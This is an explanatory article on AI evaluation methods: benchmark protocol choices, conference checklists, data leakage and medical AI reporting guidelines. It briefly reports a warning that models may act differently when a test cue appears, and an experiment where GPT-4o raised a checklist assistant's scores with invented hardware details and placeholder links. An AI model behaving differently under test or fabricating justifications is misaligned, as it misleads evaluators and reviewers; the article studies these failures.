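# Process models and checklists for reproducible and transparent AI evaluation

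## What an AI evaluation is and what it takes to repeat one

An AI evaluation is a planned test of an AI model or system that produces evidence about what it can do or how it behaves. Developers run evaluations before they release a model, government institutes and independent groups run their own, and buyers use the results to choose between products. Many evaluations are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule that lets people compare models. The public usually sees the result as a single percentage. That percentage depends on many decisions, and other equally sensible decisions would often have produced a different percentage.

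Researchers, journals, standards bodies and governments have therefore written frameworks for running and reporting evaluations. Some lay out stages to follow. Others are checklists, standard forms for recording a result, or lists of facts that a published study must contain. Consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge", according to *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in January 2026 alongside a draft guide.

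### From a question to a published score

GPQA-Diamond is one of the simplest benchmarks, with 198 graduate-level multiple-choice science questions that each have four possible answers. *Why benchmarking is hard*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tests models independently of their developers, uses it to show how much can vary even in a benchmark this simple.

Before testing a model, evaluators have to choose a construct, the ability or property they mean to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 language-model benchmarks, divides a benchmark into a phenomenon (its word for the construct), a task and a metric. In GSM8K, a popular set of grade-school word problems, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to give short answers to the problems, and the metric is an exact match with the reference answer. GSM8K problems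 also require reading comprehension and arithmetic, so a model can reason correctly and still be marked wrong for a multiplication error. Whether evaluators should give the model a calculator depends on whether the construct includes arithmetic.

The items in an evaluation are a sample from a much larger pool. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a school mathematics contest that forbids calculators and so uses numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A high score on it does not predict how well a model will handle awkward numbers. Sometimes an evaluator cannot run every item. When OpenAI evaluated its o3 and o4-mini models on SWE-bench Verified, which tests the repair of real software, it ran only 477 of the 500 problems because it could not get the infrastructure for the rest to work. Items can also change after a benchmark is released. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026)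 records that the June 2026 update to that mathematics benchmark corrected 135 of 350 problems and removed another 12, so scores from before and after the update come from different tests with the same name.

Then the team fixes the evaluation protocol, which covers the items, prompts, settings, number of runs and scoring. Four public code libraries for GPQA-Diamond use four different wordings for the instruction to the model. Some also put a system prompt (a standing instruction such as "You are a helpful assistant") before the question. Their default temperatures, which control how much chance enters the model's choice of words, are 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1. These differences have fairly little effect on this benchmark. Epoch AI tried several prompts and temperatures with OpenAI's open model gpt-oss and got averages between 74% and 80%, a spread that chance alone could explain with only 198 questions.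 Protocol choices can have a larger effect when the model works as an agent. The choice of scaffold, the software that gives the model its tools and runs it step by step, shifted SWE-bench Verified scores by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking.

Some of these choices concern elicitation, meaning the prompting, tools and tuning that bring out what a model can do. No elicitation setup is neutral, and a result from a prompt that suits a model badly is poor evidence of what the model could do with a better prompt. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends that evaluators always score models the same way, but that they decide whether to use the same prompts and settings based on the purpose of the test. The guide comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies in nine countries and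 the European Union.

Running the same model again can be difficult because a product name can cover several dated versions, and an open model can be served by several hosting companies, each with its own bugs. Epoch AI sent the same questions to the same open models through different hosts, and every model's score varied by host. Some hosts cut answers short. Amazon Bedrock did not receive the right reasoning setting from OpenRouter, the service that passed requests along, so gpt-oss performed the same at all three levels of reasoning effort. Memory limits can also affect results. While running a benchmark of command-line work, Anthropic found that a strict limit can end an attempt during a momentary spike in memory use when it would otherwise have succeeded.

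Evaluators also choose how many times to run the test. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 agent attempts at SWE-bench Verified tasks and found that a single-run score could vary by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run they picked. Scores still varied with the temperature set to zero, partly because hosts process many users' requests in batches, which can change the output. A published gain of two or three points may therefore be noise if each system was run only once.

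A short program can grade GPQA-Diamond by finding the letter in the reply. Open-ended answers need an automated grader, often a second language model, and the choice of grader can change which model ranks first. In *Benchmarks Saturate When the Model Gets Smarter Than the Judge* (Ballon, Algaba and colleagues, 2026), two graders marked the same answers from five models to 4,181 olympiad problems. Gemini 3 Pro ranked first when GPT-5 mini was the grader, but not when the grader was Omni-Judge, which came with the benchmark. Mathematicians checked a sample of the disagreements over one model's answers and found that, excluding faulty items, Omni-Judge was wrong in 96.4% of them. In one case, it had rejected a correct fraction because the model had simplified it differently.

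A model used as a grader can also give the same work different scores from one run to the next. *Beyond Unit Tests* (2026), a study of automatic marking, had models grade the same homework from 23 students five times. GPT-4.1 gave 15 of the students the same total every time. GPT-5, which could not be run at a temperature below 1, did so for 3.

Turning marks into a score requires choices as well as arithmetic. A team with several attempts per question can report the average or pass@k, the share of questions that the model solves at least once in *k* attempts. It must also decide what to do when a host returns an error instead of an answer. Epoch AI normally reruns errors before it publishes a score, but it counted them as failures when it compared hosts. In *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?*, Sarkar (2026) measured how consistently eight models extract the structure of a prompt,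 and some cases were measured more than once. The headline result differed by 7.1 points between two equally defensible rules for merging the duplicates.

The last step is the report, and people outside the team usually can't learn about a choice it omits. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from Canada's innovation ministry, sets a minimum for what to include: the purpose of the test, the method, the exact model and settings, the limits of the result (with confidence intervals), and any conflict of interest. Epoch AI, for example, discloses that OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it.

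### Two teams and one model

A hypothetical example shows the combined effect of these choices. Two teams test the same version of a model, M, on the same benchmark of 200 short-answer chemistry questions, ten of which contain misprints.

Team A wants to compare M with last year's models, so it keeps last year's protocol. M gets no tools and all 200 questions, and the grading program follows the benchmark's rule of marking an answer wrong if its unit is missing. Team B wants to know how useful M would be to a working chemist, so it accepts answers without units, drops the misprinted questions and allows a calculator.

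| Protocol | Correct | Questions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team A | 148 | 200 | 74.0% |
| ...with missing units forgiven | 156 | 200 | 78.0% |
| ...and misprinted questions dropped (M had failed all ten) | 156 | 190 | 82.1% |
| ...and a calculator allowed (Team B) | 162 | 190 | 85.3% |

The scores differ by eleven points, though neither team made a mistake, because the teams measured slightly different constructs under one benchmark name. Someone who sees only "M: 74%" and "M: 85%" may well conclude that the model improved between the two tests, or that one of the teams cheated. Anyone with both protocols could rebuild the table.

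### Reproducible, replicable, transparent, valid

Reproducibility means that another team, using the same materials and settings, gets the same result within the stated uncertainty. A third team that repeated Team A's protocol and got 73% would probably have reproduced the result. Replicability means that a new study of the same question, with new data or a new set-up, reaches the same finding. If Team A had found M better than a rival, another team would replicate that finding if it wrote 200 new chemistry questions and again found M ahead.

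(Older computing papers may use the words the other way round. The Association for Computing Machinery, or ACM, the field's main professional society, swapped its two definitions in 2020, as ACM's *New Changes to Badging Terminology* explains. Under the current wording in ACM's *Artifact Review and Badging*, an independent group reproduces a result with the original authors' code and data, and replicates it with materials of its own making.)

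Transparency is how fully a report lets readers learn what the evaluators did and why. It helps with reproduction but does not guarantee it. Sarkar released the prompts, the scripts and 293 raw outputs, which is more than most evaluators do, but the hosting company withdrew four of the eight models within ten weeks of the measurements. Anyone can still redo the analysis from the saved outputs, and a new study could try to replicate the findings on other models, but nobody can rerun the original test. Closed models also make reproduction harder, because an outsider who queries a model by name cannot confirm which model answers or tell an unannounced update from random variation.

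Evaluators also withhold some material on purpose. Epoch AI publishes the prompt and the code for FrontierMath but only 12 of its 338 problems, because public test questions tend to end up in developers' training data, and a correct answer is weak evidence of ability if the model has already seen it. ISED gives two more reasons. Some test sets contain dangerous knowledge about weapons or cyberattacks, and a full account of how testers broke a model's safeguards would show others how to do it. In such cases, evaluators can still describe how they built and checked the test set, which gives readers some grounds for judging the result but doesn't allow them to repeat it.

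A test can be perfectly reproducible and still have very little construct or external validity. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what it is meant to measure, and external validity is the degree to which the result holds outside the test conditions. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) gives a clear example, in which an automated grader ranked the same essays several times. Its rankings correlated with one another at about 0.85, where 1 means an identical order, and with the human markers' ranking at about 0.1, which is close to no relation.

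Faulty items cause the same damage on a larger scale. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports OpenAI's audit of the 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a programming benchmark the company had recommended. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation. Some of the hidden tests require details that the instructions never mention. A correct program fails such a test on every run, so rerunning the benchmark cannot expose the fault.

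The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that a model may behave differently when something in the input suggests a test. The results may then lack external validity, meaning they may not hold outside the test. Repeating the evaluation with identical inputs would not reveal this problem, because every run would contain the same cue.

### What kinds of framework there are

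A process model describes the stages of an evaluation in order and what each stage must produce. The international network's guide, for example, starts with objectives, then covers the choice of benchmark, the protocol, the code, the run and the debugging. The order matters because evaluators can report a score unaffected by prompt tuning only if they set some items aside before the tuning starts. In *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) deliberately avoid an order and instead map the parts of an evaluation (target, task, subject, inputs, evaluator, metric, analysis). Their map is useful for analysing someone else's test but less helpful for running one. No process model can guarantee good judgement within a stage, and a team can complete every stage with a badly chosen construct.

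A checklist is a list of items that an author or reviewer confirms one by one. The checklist from Bean and colleagues, for example, includes "Report uncertainty estimates for all primary scores". Checklists help people remember each item, but they do little to prevent someone from ticking an item the work doesn't fully meet, unless someone compares the tick with the work. It therefore helps that Bean and colleagues also want authors to publish an explanation for every item they skip.

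Reporting guidelines are agreed lists of what a published study must state. They don't cover how to run the study, so Team A and Team B could both comply in full and still publish scores eleven points apart, but readers could see why the scores differed. If authors follow a guideline, it can make their study transparent, and it can make reproduction possible where the model and the items remain available. It cannot fix a poor test, although it may make the test's flaws easier to spot.

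A template or standard record goes further and fixes the fields, sometimes in a form software can read. This makes it easy to compare hundreds of results and find missing entries. But the entries can still be false, and the format has no field for a choice its designers did not foresee. ISED expects evaluators to use templates increasingly often, but cautions that overly rigid standards could encourage gaming.

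Many frameworks mix these kinds. Whether people use a framework, whether their reports become more complete, and whether their evaluations improve are separate questions, and evidence on one does not settle the others. For example, a developer could fill in every field of a record for a benchmark in which 30% of the tasks are broken.

Much of this draws on two documentation formats from the late 2010s. Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed datasheets for datasets, in which the makers of a dataset answer set questions about why they built it, what it contains, how they collected it and what uses suit it. In 2019, Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards, short documents that accompany a trained model and give its intended uses and its measured performance, broken down by groups of people and by conditions. Developers now call long reports on a model's testing "model cards" or "system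 cards". The original format covered test data and metrics, but it predates the scaffolds, reasoning settings and language-model graders that can now change a score by several points.

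## Checklists for machine-learning papers

Machine-learning researchers publish mainly at conferences, which review full papers as journals do in other fields. A few conference committees can therefore change how experiments are reported across much of the field. In 2019 the organisers of NeurIPS, the field's leading conference, tried to do this.

Some evidence suggests that incomplete reporting makes results hard to reproduce. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre et al., 2020) cites Edward Raff's attempt to reproduce the results of 255 papers, which succeeded 85% of the time when the original authors helped and 4% of the time when they didn't reply. Much of the missing information evidently existed but wasn't in the papers, although authors who knew their results were sound may also have been more willing to help.

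### The 2019 programme

The NeurIPS programme had three parts. Under a new code policy, the organisers expected, but did not require, authors to release their code by the deadline for the final version if their accepted paper presented a new algorithm. In a reproducibility challenge, volunteers, some of them students doing a course project, chose accepted papers and tried to reproduce the results. Participants from 73 institutions took on 173 papers. The third part was a checklist, which authors had to complete when they submitted a paper and again with the final version. The organisers based it largely on the journal *Nature*'s checklist for the life sciences. Medical journals had long used a similar list, CONSORT, for randomised trials.

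Authors answered "yes", "no" or "not applicable" to each item and could add a comment. The items covered the description of the algorithm or model, how the team ran the experiments, the definition of each measure, and the error bars. Authors said they had clearly defined their measures in 87% of submissions but, oddly, marked error bars as not applicable in 36%. Theory papers, which may have no measurements, can't account for most of that 36%, since authors listed theory as the main subject of only 9% of submissions.

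The figure that people usually quote from the programme is the share of papers with code:

| Conference | Policy on code | With code at submission | With code in final version |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2018 | Authors may submit it | no figure | under 50% |
| ICML 2019 | Strongly encouraged | 36% | 67% |
| NeurIPS 2019 | Expected, not required | 40% | 74.4% |

The checklist may not explain the rise from under 50% to 74.4%. The 74.4% describes final versions, while the share was 40% at submission, when authors first filled in the checklist. *From Guidelines to Practice* (2026), a study of reproducibility in computational social science, comes close to crediting the checklist when it reports that over 75% of NeurIPS submissions included reproducibility materials "when prompted by a checklist".

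The code policy also changed in the year the checklist was introduced, and either could have caused the rise in code sharing. ICML, the second-largest machine-learning conference, reached 67% that year with a code policy alone and adopted a version of the checklist only in 2020. Code sharing may have been growing anyway. The organisers couldn't isolate the checklist's effect because they had no comparable group of researchers who never saw it, such as random assignment would have given them. Pineau and colleagues say they have no conclusive evidence that any part of the programme improved the quality of papers.

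Data from a longer period makes the checklist's contribution look smaller. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) follows five AI conferences from 2014 to 2024 and tracks how many papers documented each of seven items that matter for reproduction. If checklists had worked, documentation should have improved faster after their introduction. It did so in 15 of 35 comparisons, slightly fewer than half. Authors were already documenting more before any conference required a checklist. This is better evidence than a single year's jump, but it doesn't rule out an effect. A share that is already high has little room to rise, and because researchers submit to several conferences, a checklist at one may have changed habits at the others.

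### The checklist in 2025 and 2026

In 2021 the NeurIPS programme chairs merged the reproducibility list with a separate requirement to discuss a paper's effects on society. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2021) explain in *Introducing the NeurIPS 2021 Paper Checklist* that they also moved the list from the submission website into the paper template, so that authors would see the questions while writing.

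The 2026 version has 16 items. Authors confirm that their claims match their results, that they discuss limitations and that their proofs are complete. Five items cover experiments: the information needed to reproduce the results, access to code and data, experimental settings, statistical uncertainty, and computing resources. Most of the rest concern ethics, licences, safeguards and the treatment of human participants. In the last item, which was not on the 2024 list, authors declare any language model that is an important or unusual part of their method.

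The guidance for some items is demanding. Authors who show error bars should state which source of variation the bars capture (such as the random starting point of training or the choice of test data), how they calculated them, and whether they show a standard deviation or a standard error. Under computing resources, authors should disclose whether the whole project, including failed attempts, used more computing than the reported experiments. Readers otherwise have no way to learn that failed attempts preceded a successful experiment.

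The NeurIPS (2026) handbook requires every author to complete the checklist, and under the accompanying NeurIPS guidelines, the conference will reject a paper without review if the checklist is missing. But authors may answer "no" to a question if they give a reason, such as that error bars would have needed too much computing or that the code is proprietary. Reviewers can't reject a paper just for lacking code, unless the code is central to the contribution, as it is for a new open-source benchmark.

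Reviewers decide how much weight to give the answers. The handbook invites them to use the checklist as a tool and tells them to reward authors who are open about limitations, and NeurIPS gave reviewers the same advice in 2025. The checklist guidelines go a little further and call it "one of the factors" in the evaluation. In 2019, the organisers asked reviewers whether the answers had helped them, and 34% said yes. Papers with "yes" answers to many of the questions also had higher acceptance rates that year. This may be because better papers can answer "yes" more often, but an anxious author could easily conclude that answering "no" would hurt their chances.

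The answers are harder to interpret than they need to be because the rules allow "NA" to mean either that a question does not apply or that the information is not available. Without a written explanation, a reader can't tell whether a paper didn't need error bars or its authors lost the data.

### A language model as checklist assistant

*Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (Goldberg, Ullah and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which 2024 NeurIPS authors could have a language model check their checklist answers before they submitted. For each of the 15 questions then on the checklist, OpenAI's GPT-4 received the paper, the author's answer and the author's justification, and it returned comments and a score of 0, 0.5 or 1. Authors saw green for a 1 and orange, meaning "needs improvement", for anything lower. Reviewers did not see the results.

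The team received 539 responses to a survey at registration and 234 submissions, which covered 184 different papers because some authors submitted revised versions. Of the 63 people who also completed the survey afterwards, about 70% found the assistant useful and about 70% planned to change something. They had expected more of it beforehand. The people who answered the second survey had been no more enthusiastic at registration than those who didn't, but participation was voluntary, so authors who distrusted the idea presumably never registered.

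The assistant marked submissions harshly, giving every one orange on at least 8 of the 15 questions and more than half of them orange on 12 or more. Of the 52 survey responses that described problems, 20 reported inaccuracy and 14 excessive strictness. In one case the assistant mistook a thought experiment for a real one and responded with a request for more detail about the set-up.

It's harder to tell whether the papers improved. Asked in the survey what they would change, 14 authors said they would improve their checklist justifications, and 6 said they would add details about experiments, datasets or computing. Authors submitted 40 papers twice and rewrote at least one justification for 39 of them. More than half of the rewritten justifications at least doubled in length. Goldberg and colleagues compared the two checklists but did not measure changes in the manuscripts, and they had no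 control group, so it's unclear whether the longer answers reflect better papers.

The team then tested whether authors could raise the assistant's scores without changing their papers. A second model, GPT-4o, rewrote the justifications over three rounds, using the assistant's feedback each time, and average scores rose on 14 of the 15 questions. The assistant gave full marks to some false justifications, in which GPT-4o described hardware that the paper never mentioned or gave a placeholder web address for the code. The assistant couldn't open links to check the address, but it had the paper's text and could have caught the invented hardware. A current model would probably catch more of these errors, but a conference that used such an assistant to enforce its checklist would still mostly reward well-written justifications, which authors can now produce in seconds.

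### REFORMS and the problem of leakage

*REFORMS* (Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues, 2023) provides a 32-item checklist for research that uses machine learning to support a claim about something else, such as which patients will fall ill or where a civil war will break out. Many researchers do this kind of work, and they make somewhat different mistakes from researchers who present a new method, as a typical NeurIPS paper does.

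The checklist reflects a consensus among only the nineteen researchers who wrote it, who came from computer science, data science, mathematics, the social sciences and biomedicine. They began with the steps of a typical study and three earlier checklists: one from NeurIPS, one for medical prediction models and one for medical imaging. After an online meeting, they edited the list together, cut items that would apply to only a few studies, and independently marked any that were unclear. They deliberately took no side where experts still disagree about method, so the list targets errors that few people would defend.

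| Module | Items | Example of what authors must report |
|---|---|---|
| Study goals | 3 | The population the claim is about |
| Computational reproducibility | 5 | The exact version of the code |
| Data quality | 7 | Why the sample represents that population |
| Data preprocessing | 3 | Which samples they excluded, and why |
| Modeling | 6 | Why the baselines are a fair comparison |
| Data leakage | 3 | How they kept test information out of training |
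| Metrics and uncertainty | 3 | Why the chosen measure suits the task |
| Generalizability and limitations | 2 | Where they do not expect the findings to hold |

Each module addresses a known failure. The reproducibility items call for data and code with the paper because promises to share them later are rarely kept. In a study of 1,792 biomedical papers whose authors had promised to share data on request, 93% did not share it. The item on baselines targets teams that tune their own method carefully but barely tune the one they compare it with. The item on measures would catch a model that looks accurate only because it always gives the answer that is correct in most cases.

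The leakage module targets a common error that is easy to miss. Leakage is a false connection between a model's inputs and the right answer, created by how researchers collected, processed or divided the data. Often, information from the test set has reached the model during training. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, found reports of leakage affecting 294 papers in 17 fields, which they regard as a lower bound.

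Suppose a hospital wants a model that detects a disease and has 400 scans, two from each of 200 patients. Both scans of a patient have the same diagnosis. The team randomly assigns 320 scans to the training set and keeps the other 80 for the test. For each test scan, there is about a four-in-five chance that the patient's other scan is in the training set, so this will be true of about 64 of the 80. Suppose also that the model correctly diagnoses 75% of new patients, but that it recognises the anatomy of any patient in the training set and repeats the diagnosis it learned.

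| How the team divides the scans | From familiar patients | From new patients | Correct | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 64, all correct | 16, of which 12 correct | 76 of 80 | 95% |
| By patient, both scans on the same side | 0 | 80, of which 60 correct | 60 of 80 | 75% |

The hospital needs the model for new patients, so 75% is the right figure. The other 20 points come entirely from how the team divided the scans, and anyone who reruns the team's code will get 95% again.

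An author who wrote "we split the scans at random" could truthfully tick the NeurIPS checklist item on experimental settings, because the sentence specifies the split. Such a split could still put scans from the same patient in both the training and test sets, which a sharp reviewer might notice. REFORMS instead has authors explain how they dealt with related samples in the two sets, such as several samples from the same patient. A team that had never considered the problem would have to think about it to answer.

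Leakage also takes other forms. Epic, a health-software company, built a model to predict sepsis that used antibiotic prescriptions as an input, although doctors usually prescribe antibiotics after they diagnose sepsis. In 21 papers on premature birth, researchers added extra samples of the rare cases before they split the data, which made the test set artificially similar to the training set. Kapoor and Narayanan also reviewed research on civil-war prediction, where political scientists believed that complex machine-learning models far outperformed logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method. Every paper they reviewed that claimed this advantage had a leak. Once they corrected the errors, the complex models did not do substantively better.

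Benchmark questions that end up in a language model's training data cause the same kind of error. But only the developer of a closed model knows what was in its training data, so other evaluators can't honestly complete the checklist's leakage items. Kapoor and colleagues call such models a grey area and let authors and referees decide whether the checklist is useful in these cases.

REFORMS appeared in *Science Advances* in 2024, and the EQUATOR Network lists it in its large register of reporting guidelines for health research. The listing helps people find the checklist but is little evidence of how many use it.

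### Box-ticking

The usual objection to these checklists is that authors can complete them without changing their practices. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026), a position paper, argues that the NeurIPS checklist "verifies intention, not execution", and that a researcher who had fabricated results could complete REFORMS just as easily.

There is decent evidence that some authors fill in checklists carelessly. Language-processing conferences use a checklist that, according to ACL Rolling Review, draws largely on the 2021 NeurIPS list. One of these conferences, EMNLP, released the completed checklists of all its accepted papers for 2025. *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?* (Jinnath and Zhao, 2026) analysed 73,922 answers from 3,214 of them. Authors who answer "no" are supposed to explain why, and 44.9% of these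 explanations were empty or poor. In 6% of the checklists, the answer to a main question contradicted the answers to the questions under it. The paper also cites an earlier analysis of 10,405 submissions in which some authors had given the same answer to every item.

These figures reflect how carefully authors filled in the form, but not how many "yes" answers were false. A very short explanation can still be honest. Jinnath and Zhao recommend a minimum word count, but this seems unlikely to help much because GPT-4o was able to lengthen explanations at NeurIPS by adding hardware that nobody had mentioned.

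Few studies check authors' checklist answers against their papers. The 2019 NeurIPS programme did so for only one item, whether code was provided. About 40% of authors said they had provided code at submission, and at least one reviewer confirmed this for 71.5% of those papers. For the rest, some authors may have ticked the box wrongly, and some reviewers may have missed the code. Reviewers reported 5,298 times that a paper came with code, but they had looked at the code in only 2,255 of those cases.

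Defenders of checklists can answer that most bad reporting isn't fraud. "We want to keep honest people honest," Arvind Narayanan, one of the REFORMS authors, said in a Princeton University announcement. The team in the scan example wasn't lying, and the right question could have prevented its mistake. A checklist can also make honest omissions visible. *Reproducibility in NLP* (2023) explains that an earlier language-processing checklist did not require authors to include any of the listed information in the paper. They only had to state whether they had, and reviewers could see the answers.

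Biomedicine provides some evidence that checklists make reports more complete. *Reproducibility in Machine Learning-based Research* (2024) describes a review of 943 articles in which mandatory checklists increased the inclusion of the main methodological information by 65%. However, *From Guidelines to Practice* notes that most research on checklists has not measured whether other people can then reproduce the results.

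Another response is to check the answers. *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (2026) describes a system in which authors state how much of each table and figure of results in the main text their code and data can reproduce. An AI agent then runs the code according to their instructions and drafts a query wherever the outcome doesn't match what they declared. In a demonstration case, the authors state in their checklist that one command will regenerate a table to within 0.001, which the agent can test. This check is much stronger than the 2024 assistant's, because the agent works from the code rather than the justification. However, it would still have passed the leaking scan model, because that model's code reliably produces 95%.

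Checking also can't help with questions missing from the list. *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (2026) describes 22 concerns about how researchers evaluate models and compares them with the two conference checklists. The NeurIPS list touches on 6 and the language-processing list on 8, mostly through items about data splits, uncertainty and computing resources. Fourteen of the 22 concerns appear in neither list, and the review provides an additional checklist to prompt authors about them.

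## Medical reporting guidelines and VERSIO-AI

Medicine has used reporting guidelines for three decades, so we have much more evidence about them than about any AI checklist. The best known is CONSORT, the guideline for randomised trials, which a group of trial researchers, statisticians, epidemiologists and journal editors first published in 1996. They wanted reports to contain the facts that readers need to judge a trial, such as whether the doctors who enrolled patients could tell which treatment the next patient would get. A doctor who can tell may steer sicker patients away from a new drug, which then looks better than it is. Trials prevent this with allocation concealment, for example by using numbered containers that look identical. If a report doesn't mention concealment, readers can't know whether the trial had it.

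### How medicine makes a reporting guideline

To produce the *CONSORT 2025 statement*, Hopewell, Chan and colleagues (2025) drew up a list of possible changes from published criticism of the 2010 version and research on bias in trials. They then ran a Delphi survey, which puts the same proposals to a large group over several rounds to find out where people agree. In the first round, 317 people rated how far they agreed with including each item, and 290 remained for the third. Most were statisticians or other methods specialists, but the group also included trial investigators, clinicians, journal editors and 17 patient representatives. Thirty invited experts discussed the results at a two-day meeting, and a smaller group settled the wording.

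CONSORT 2025 consists of a 30-item checklist and a diagram that shows how many participants entered, left and finished a trial. A companion document gives the reason for each item and examples of good reporting from published trials. Items new in 2025 include how the team looked for harms, how it handled missing data and where others can get the data and code.

This process gives a guideline broad support, but a vote measures opinion, and the result can depend on how an item is worded. When another group drew up CONSORT's extension for AI, an item on poor-quality data got 77% of the votes, short of the 80% threshold. After the group reworded it and voted again, 97% were in favour.

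Journals then endorse the guideline. More than 600 have endorsed CONSORT, according to *Update on the endorsement of CONSORT by high impact factor journals*. A journal usually does this by supporting, recommending or requiring CONSORT in its instructions to authors. Its editors don't necessarily compare manuscripts with the checklist.

### Whether endorsement made trial reports more complete

The best evidence comes from a Cochrane review summarised in *Does use of the CONSORT Statement impact the completeness of reporting* (Turner, Shamseer and colleagues, 2012). The review pooled 50 evaluations of 16,604 trials. Its main analysis compared trials in journals that endorsed CONSORT with trials in other journals on 27 outcomes: the 22 items of the 2001 checklist, four details about blinding and a total score. Endorsing journals did better on 25 of the 27, but only five differences were statistically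 significant at the reviewers' strict 1% level. Four of those five appear at the top of this table, and the fifth was the total score.

| What the report described adequately | Endorsing journals relative to others | 99% confidence interval | Trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allocation concealment | 1.81 | 1.25 to 2.61 | 2,396 |
| How the team chose the sample size | 1.61 | 1.13 to 2.29 | 1,843 |
| How the team generated the random sequence | 1.59 | 1.38 to 1.84 | 2,231 |
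| Scientific background | 1.07 | 1.01 to 1.14 | 513 |
| Details of the treatments | 1.00 | 0.95 to 1.05 | 638 |
| Who could take part | 0.95 | 0.56 to 1.62 | 683 |

A ratio of 1.81 means that if 30 in 100 trials in other journals described their allocation concealment adequately, about 54 in 100 would do so in endorsing journals. The large differences are in technical safeguards, which authors easily leave out. Nearly all authors describe the treatments anyway, so a checklist adds little there. The small advantage for scientific background was no longer statistically significant when the reviewers excluded evaluations that didn't fit their definition of endorsement.

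None of the 50 evaluations was an experiment. Journals that endorse CONSORT may also have stricter editors, and Hopewell and colleagues accept that "a causal effect cannot be proven". Three of the five people who wrote the summary also lead the CONSORT group, so they have an interest in the result. But the review may understate what CONSORT could do. Many journals endorsed it only vaguely, so the review mostly measured the effect of recommending the checklist, and enforcing it might have a larger effect.

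All of this evidence is about how completely trials are reported. A trial with no allocation concealment can satisfy CONSORT by reporting that it had none, even though the trial is poorly designed.

### Guidelines for medical AI

Medical researchers have since written AI versions of several guidelines, each for one kind of study. The table uses a hypothetical skin-cancer tool to illustrate the main ones. The descriptions of their scope mostly follow *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026).

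| Guideline | Study it serves | Example |
|---|---|---|
| TRIPOD+AI (2024) | Building or testing a prediction model | A model estimates the chance that a mole will become cancerous |
| TRIPOD-LLM (2025) | The same, extended to language models | A language model suggests a diagnosis from a patient's notes |
| STARD-AI (2025) | Diagnostic accuracy | Researchers compare the tool's verdicts with biopsies |
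| DECIDE-AI (2022) | Early clinical use of a decision aid | A few clinics try the tool with real patients |
| SPIRIT-AI (2020) | The plan for a trial | A team publishes its protocol |
| CONSORT-AI (2020) | The results of a trial | Patients receive care with or without the tool, at random |

CONSORT-AI adds 14 items to the 2010 version of CONSORT, which the 2025 version replaced. Liu, Cruz Rivera and colleagues explain the reason for each item in *Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence* (2020). They had few examples to learn from, because only seven of the 316 registered trials of medical AI they found in 2019 had published results.

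Several of the items would make little sense for a drug trial. A drug's formula normally stays the same throughout a trial, but a developer can update software halfway through, so authors must state which version of the algorithm they used. They should also say whether it changed during the trial and whether the earlier studies they rely on tested the same version. Another item covers the exclusion of data as well as people. A patient may be eligible for a CT scan but produce a scan too blurred for the system to read. If researchers drop such scans without saying so, the system will look more reliable than it would in a hospital that has to treat every patient.

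Other items cover how people select the system's input and act on its output. For a system that detects polyps in the bowel, authors should explain whether a doctor picked the video clips it analysed and how much skill that took. For one that detects skin cancer, they should explain how doctors used its output, such as removing a lesion whenever the system put the probability above 80%. Two trials of the same software could reach different results because their doctors used different thresholds.

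Authors must also report any analysis of the system's errors, or explain why they did none. Liu and colleagues worried that software can make unforeseen mistakes and repeat them wherever hospitals install it. They left out systems that keep learning during use, because in 2020 they knew of no real examples in healthcare.

### How well authors follow them

*Concordance of randomised controlled trials for artificial intelligence interventions...* (Martindale, Llewellyn and colleagues, 2024) checked 65 trials from the two years after CONSORT-AI came out. The median trial met 90% of the items, counting both the original CONSORT items and those added for AI. This score may overstate the quality of reporting, because it counts an item as met when it doesn't apply and gives every item equal weight. All 65 trials stated the system's output, which would be hard to leave out, but only 20% met the item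 on the algorithm's version and 42% the item on whether others could get access to the system or its code. Anyone who wanted to repeat one of these trials would need to know both.

Few authors seem to have used CONSORT-AI. Ten of the 65 trials reported following it, and their median score was 96%, compared with 84% for the 41 that mentioned no guideline. Careful authors may be more likely both to follow the guideline and to report thoroughly. Of the 52 journals involved, two required CONSORT-AI and one recommended it, while 28 required the general CONSORT list. Trials in those 28 journals had a higher median score even on the AI items (86%, compared with 79% where the journal required no guideline). Since the general list doesn't contain those items, at least part of that difference probably comes from stricter editing.

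The reviewers also had trouble applying some items. They often disagreed about whether a passage belonged under the item on which data the trial excluded or the item on how it handled bad data. They found it hard to say what would count as a performance error for chatbots that deliver therapy.

Medical papers on language models often omit details of how the model was used. Gringras and Salahshoor cite an audit by Ko and colleagues of 159 medical papers in leading journals. In that audit, 96.9% of papers named the model version, but only 49.1% gave the exact prompt, 15.1% covered randomness in the model's answers and 6.3% stated whether the model had web access. Reviews of narrower fields found similar gaps. *Clinical applications and limitations of large language models in nephrology* applied TRIPOD-LLM to 23 studies and found that many omitted details of prompting and few shared code. None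 of the eight studies in *Multiturn Large Language Model–Based Conversational Agents for Patients With Cancer and Caregivers* reported its prompts in full, and only one cited a guideline for language-model research.

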